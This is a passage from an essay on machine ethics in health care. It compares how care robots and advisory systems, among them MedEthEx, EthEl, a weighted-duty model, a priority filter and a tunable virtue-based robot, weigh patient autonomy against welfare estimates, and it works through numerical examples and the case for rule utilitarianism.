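The patient's refusal is fully autonomous in nine of the 18 cases, and in those nine MedEthEx needs no estimate of harm or benefit. Someone still has to judge whether the patient understands the illness and is free from fear and pressure. That judgement can be difficult, but it concerns how the patient reached the decision rather than how much welfare is at stake.

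In the other nine cases, the answer depends on welfare. If the doctor in case 4 thought that surgery would improve the man's life only somewhat, the scores would be identical to those in case 2, and the program would advise her to accept his refusal. The scale also combines a harm's likelihood and severity, which JEREMY's user enters separately, so a one-in-ten chance of death has no obvious score.

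Each MedEthEx case concerns a single patient, so the system doesn't have to compare people. Anderson and colleagues left out justice, the fourth duty in the medical framework they used, though they hoped to add it later. They also intended each score to reflect the intensity and duration of an effect and the number of people affected. To use MedEthEx on the ward, someone would therefore have to give the duty to prevent harm a single score that combines Ms A's pain with Mr B's risk of falling, and so would be doing the utilitarian sum within that duty.

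### Reminders and refusals

The Andersons next applied their approach to a robot that reminds people to take medicine. The system, EthEl, ran on a small humanoid robot called Nao, and the software company Franz Inc. calls it the first robot programmed with an ethical principle. As the Andersons explain in Scientific American, the principle determines how often the robot reminds a patient. If she refuses, the robot must also decide whether to leave her alone or tell a doctor or another carer.

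To time an alert well, the robot needs accurate estimates of how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Suppose the harm rises steadily from 0 to 2 over eight hours, and the robot alerts a nurse when the harm reaches 1, after four hours. If the doctor had guessed that the harm would take 24 hours to build up, the robot would alert the nurse after 12. The ethical principle is the same in both cases, but the wrong estimate delays help by eight hours.

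The same article describes a hypothetical choice that needs no such estimate. Two residents want to watch different television programmes at 11 o'clock, and the robot gives the remote control to the one who missed her programme the day before. A utilitarian robot would have to estimate how much each resident would enjoy her programme, whereas taking turns requires only a record of who chose last. Taking turns works here because the stakes are small and roughly equal, but it would be a bad way to share one oxygen mask between two patients.

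Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *A Value Driven Agent*, extend the approach to a robot with several tasks. The robot uses its sensors and records to detect, for example, that its battery is low, that a reminder is due, that someone has refused medicine or that a resident has not moved for a long time. It fills in a table of actions and duties from these facts and uses the principle to choose the ethically preferable action. A user no longer has to type in scores during the night. But someone still has to decide beforehand how bad each situation is, and "refused medication" could mean refusing a vitamin tablet or insulin.

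In *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent*, the Andersons describe an automated dialogue that helps an ethicist identify the relevant features of a robot's actions, the range of intensities for each feature and the duties that follow. An ethicist can specify that harm matters and how finely to grade it, but estimating how much harm a particular missed dose will do requires medical knowledge that the dialogue doesn't provide.

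### A weighted sum of duties

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, kept the utilitarian aim and used duties as a shortcut to it. They thought tracing every consequence of an action for everyone would take too much computation, so their program estimates how well each action serves autonomy, the prevention of harm and the patient's benefit. It then multiplies these estimates by weights of 1, 0.74 and 0.52 and adds the results.

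The program matched expert ethicists in six cases of refused treatment, but it needed an extra rule for one of them, the religious refusal of an antibiotic. With the program's weights, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76 and accepting scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, so the health worker would keep pressing the patient. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added 2 points to the score of any action that fully respects autonomy. Different weights would not have worked, because their cases contain the same contradiction as MedEthEx's.

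The decision about the man with the growth on his face still depends heavily on the estimates. Trying again scores −0.5 + 0.52 = 0.02 and accepting scores −0.02. Pontier and Hoorn report 0.04 and −0.04, which is nearly as close. If the doctor estimated the benefit of surgery at 0.9 instead of 1, the score for trying again would fall to about −0.03, and she would not try again.

A later version, which Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues describe in *Moral Coppélia*, replaces the single estimate of autonomy with six:

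autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection × self-determination

Self-determination is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. If a patient scores 0.8 on everything and the three weights add up to 1, her autonomy is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so a decision that is fairly good in every respect counts as less than half autonomous. The formula represents autonomy in more detail, but the designer has to set five more numbers, any of which could be wrong.

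### A strict priority for saving life

A designer could instead give one duty absolute priority over all the others. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, test this idea with an imaginary hospital robot that serves three patients in separate rooms. One patient needs resuscitation. The robot has enough power to resuscitate her but not to return to its charging station afterwards, and other patients are likely to need resuscitation later.

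Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot is sure to save her if it stays, and that if it recharges instead, it has an 80 per cent chance of saving each of two later patients. Recharging saves an expected 1.6 lives and resuscitating saves 1, so a robot that maximised lives saved would leave her to die. Baum and colleagues think that, overall, it ought to stay. They add that even an ethicist who disagrees should not want the maximising robot built, because people would not trust a machine they had seen turn away from a dying patient. An act utilitarian can count this loss of trust, though it might not outweigh the extra 0.6 lives. An act utilitarian might also ask why the example doesn't allow someone to push the robot to its charger.

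They solve this by filtering the robot's options before it compares utilities. If a request has high priority, the robot must answer it. If the request has low priority and answering would leave the robot stranded, it must recharge. Otherwise both actions are permissible, and the robot takes the one with the higher expected utility. The filter settles the resuscitation case without any estimate of how many patients will need help later. If two patients needed resuscitation at once, a rule of saving life would permit helping either, so the robot would still need its estimates to choose between them.

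The filter also requires the robot to know what each request is for, and this robot doesn't know. Baum and colleagues withhold that information deliberately, since patients who could mark their own requests as urgent might always do so. Suppose a call has a 1 per cent chance of being a cardiac arrest and a 99 per cent chance of being a request for water, and answering it would leave the robot stranded with a flat battery. If any chance of saving a life took strict priority, the robot would have to answer, and it would often strand itself over a request for water.

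To deal with such uncertainty, Baum and colleagues suggest weighing each principle by its importance and by the probability that it applies. With a weight of 100 for saving life and 1 for staying charged, answering the call scores 0.01 × 100 = 1 and recharging scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the robot answers. Choosing a weight of 100 means judging that ignoring one cardiac arrest is as bad as running out of power 100 times, which is the kind of judgement the priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

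### A robot that may bend its rules

Even good rules may not suit every workplace. Pontier and Hoorn mention that staff on a post-natal ward loved a delivery robot called TUG, while staff on a cancer ward found the same robot rude and sometimes kicked it. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) designed a robot that a care home could adjust to its own values, and tested it in a simulation.

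In the simulation, a resident acknowledges a reminder to take medicine but doesn't take it. The robot can remind him again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. Its rules require it to obey the resident and to report any dose he misses after acknowledging a reminder. It may break a rule only if the action resembles ones that an experienced care practitioner approved in similar cases and fits the robot's "character", a set of numbers for how much it values autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

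Ramanayake and Nallur gave four robots different characters and ran each through six cases, which varied in how important the medicine was and how many doses the resident had already missed. The table shows two cases in which the resident had missed no earlier doses.

| Robot's character | Painkiller | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding him | Alerts the care worker |
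| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds him, then records the missed dose | Alerts the care worker |
| Moderate on all three | Reminds him, then records the missed dose | Alerts the care worker |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds him, then alerts the care worker | Alerts the care worker |

When a missed dose could kill, all four robots behaved identically, because the practitioner's advice matched the rule. Their characters affected their behaviour only when less was at stake. This is a sensible safeguard, since a care home can't accidentally adjust the robot so that it ignores a missed dose of insulin.

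Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, and the average was 4.1. The ethicists had to take the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's advice into account, so the ratings partly measure whether each robot acted in character. They gave similar ratings to a robot that recorded the missed painkiller and one that reported it. The ratings therefore can't show which of these actions is better for the resident.

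The robot still relies on welfare estimates. Its designers scored the importance of each medicine from 1 to 3 and used a formula to calculate wellbeing from that score and the number of missed doses. They also scored each action for autonomy, such as 0.5 for recording a missed dose, −0.7 for reporting it and −1 for physically restraining the resident. Ramanayake and Nallur say that the simulation is deliberately simple and that a real robot would need more accurate utility models. But in their design, an inaccurate score does less harm than it would if the robot simply added up the scores, because the robot can't break a rule because of its scores alone.

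### Asking people which rules to use

Designers could skip the scores and ask people directly what a robot may do. In an online survey, 223 people in the United States considered the case of Annie, who refuses her medicine and will become ill as a result. They saw eight versions, in which the illness ranged from trivial to severely disabling, and chose which of 12 actions the robot could take. Some actions affected Annie's privacy, such as telling her doctor. Others affected her autonomy, from repeating the request to restraining her.

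For about half of the combinations of illness and action, more than 75 per cent of the respondents agreed. The researchers drew five rules from the answers:

- The robot should always repeat the request.
- It should never restrain a person.
- It should always do something about a refusal when the patient has acute schizophrenia.
- If the illness is severe, it should record the refusal and inform a doctor or someone the patient trusts.
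- If the illness is less severe, it should never restrict the patient's autonomy.

The robot can follow the first two rules without estimating anyone's welfare. Someone who thinks that restraint violates a right can also justify the second rule without an estimate. A utilitarian who supports that rule needs an estimate to justify it, but has to make that estimate only once. The last two rules depend on how severe the illness is. The researchers chose the survey's illnesses using published disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. These weights also came from surveys, so the last two rules depend on welfare estimates that other members of the public had already made.

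The survey's designers wanted rules from patients, families and professionals, but recruited respondents through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and few of them worked in health care. A 75 per cent majority still leaves up to a quarter of people who disagree, and Annie may be one of them. Respondents showed little agreement about when the robot should tell others about a mild illness, and a robot that reminds people about painkillers would often face that question.

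### Learning from the people who do the job

A robot can also learn from what experts do, without anyone stating a rule. On a labour ward, a resource nurse decides which room each patient goes to and which nurse looks after her. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, one resource nurse coordinates 10 nurses and 20 patients (Crowe, 2016, *MIT Robot Schedules Tasks on Labor Floor*). Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, built a system that learned from experts' demonstrations to recommend these decisions, such as where to move a patient or which nurse to assign to a caesarean section.

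*Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* reports an experiment in which nurses and doctors received good and bad recommendations from either a robot or a computer. They accepted the good recommendations 90 per cent of the time. Their error rates were similar with the robot and the computer, despite the common fear that people trust a robot too readily because it has a body. When the quality of the advice changed, participants adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately if it came from the robot. The researchers then ran a pilot in which a Nao robot assisted resource nurses on a real labour ward.

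This system needs no welfare score for any patient, because the experts' decisions already reflect their judgement of who needs what. But the robot also learns the experts' mistakes, such as underrating some patients' pain, and other nurses with the same bias would not notice them in its advice. A 90 per cent acceptance rate therefore shows that professionals agree with the recommendations. A hospital would have to measure the health of mothers and babies to find out whether they do better.

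The method also needs many examples of the kind of decision the robot will face. Staff on a labour ward provide such examples on every shift, but a robot in a private home might have to respond to a fire without any examples of how people have dealt with one.

### Rules chosen for their results

Utilitarians can accept many of these duties and limits, because following a fixed rule may produce more welfare than calculating each time. Rule utilitarians go further and hold that an action is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare.

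Küçükuncular defends a version of this view for the NHS, in which institutions should choose the rules with the best long-run effects, including effects on public trust. A rule qualifies only if people could endorse it after open, well-informed discussion, so consent won through manipulation doesn't count. Some prohibitions, such as the one on taking organs without consent, have no exceptions.

Küçükuncular gives the example of two emergency patients. Treating the critically ill one gains 5 QALYs, and treating the moderately ill one gains 6. Maximising QALYs would mean treating the second, but he argues that a rule giving some priority to the sicker patient can do more good overall, because people trust a health service that doesn't abandon the sickest. Each time the rule favours the sicker patient in a case like this, 1 QALY is lost, so the added trust has to produce more than 1 QALY in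 return. Someone therefore has to estimate what public trust is worth in QALYs, which is harder to measure than either patient's recovery.

Other rules have effects that a hospital can count. *Navigating Conflicts of Duty in Contexts of Compassionate Care* (Ayala, Castillo and Pariseau‐Legault, 2026) describes a nurse preparing medicines for several patients. One of them needs an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding if the dose is too high. The nurse checks the dose with a colleague, which delays the other patients' routine medicines, such as vitamins. Ayala and colleagues justify the delay with preference utilitarianism, which treats welfare as the satisfaction of people's preferences. They think nurses can apply it by making rough distinctions, such as between acute distress and needs that can wait, without measuring preferences precisely.

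A hospital could turn this nurse's choice into a rule that staff and robots always double-check anticoagulants. Suppose one unchecked dose in 1,000 contains an error that loses 500 points of welfare, a second check catches 80 per cent of these errors, and the delay to other patients loses 0.1 points. The rule would then gain 0.001 × 0.8 × 500 − 0.1 = 0.3 points per dose on average. A nurse who decided each time would find this gain hard to see and might conclude that checking was a waste of time, because 999 of every 1,000 unchecked doses would turn out fine. A hospital that reviewed 100,000 unchecked doses would expect to find about 100 errors.

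### Estimating earlier

The choice of rules therefore still depends on welfare estimates, but people can make those estimates in advance, with more data and more time. Suppose a hospital wants a rule for what a robot should do when it is at an unsteady patient's bedside and someone else on the ward is in pain. The hospital could try "stay" for 400 such nights and "call the nurse" for another 400. If total welfare varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 3, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is 3 × √(2/400), or about 0.21, compared with 1.22 for a single night in the earlier ward example. Staff would also have time to ask patients how they had felt and to find out what happened to relatives and to people who had to wait.

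If staff share a tendency to underrate pain when they score the results, running the trial for more nights would not remove that bias, and asking the patients would help more.

A robot following a fixed rule also ignores whatever is unusual about a particular night. Suppose staying is better by 2 points on 80 per cent of nights, and calling is better by 2 points on the rest. A robot that always stays loses an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points a night compared with perfect choices. A robot that judges each night separately and is wrong 30 per cent of the time loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the fixed rule is better. If the second robot were wrong only 10 per cent of the time, it would lose 0.2 and do better than the rule. When the stakes are the same every night, the rule is better if exceptions to it are rarer than the second robot's mistakes.

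The best design may combine a fixed rule with the robot's own estimates. A robot could start from the hospital's record of past nights and depart from the usual choice only when tonight's evidence is strong enough. If its probabilities were accurate, it would do at least as well on average as the fixed rule alone.

Exceptions matter more when the stakes are higher. Suppose that on the unusual nights another patient is choking, and calling is 20 points better than staying. The robot that always stays loses an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 points a night. The robot that is wrong 30 per cent of the time loses 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 20, or about 1.7 points. The hospital can improve the rule by having the robot stay unless another patient is choking.

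Philosophers have long debated whether such exceptions make rule utilitarianism collapse into act utilitarianism. If the designer adds every exception that would increase welfare, following the rule leads to exactly the same actions as maximising the sum of welfare. In a robot, the process should stop sooner, because an exception helps only if the robot can tell when it applies. A robot may be able to recognise choking fairly reliably, but an exception for "whenever the other patient's pain outweighs the risk of a fall" would make it depend again on its welfare estimates for everyone on the ward, including their errors.

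Even the simplest version of the rule needs a threshold for who counts as unsteady. As in the example of the thump in the night, the best threshold depends on how bad a fall is compared with a wait, so the designer has to estimate both before the robot starts work on the ward.
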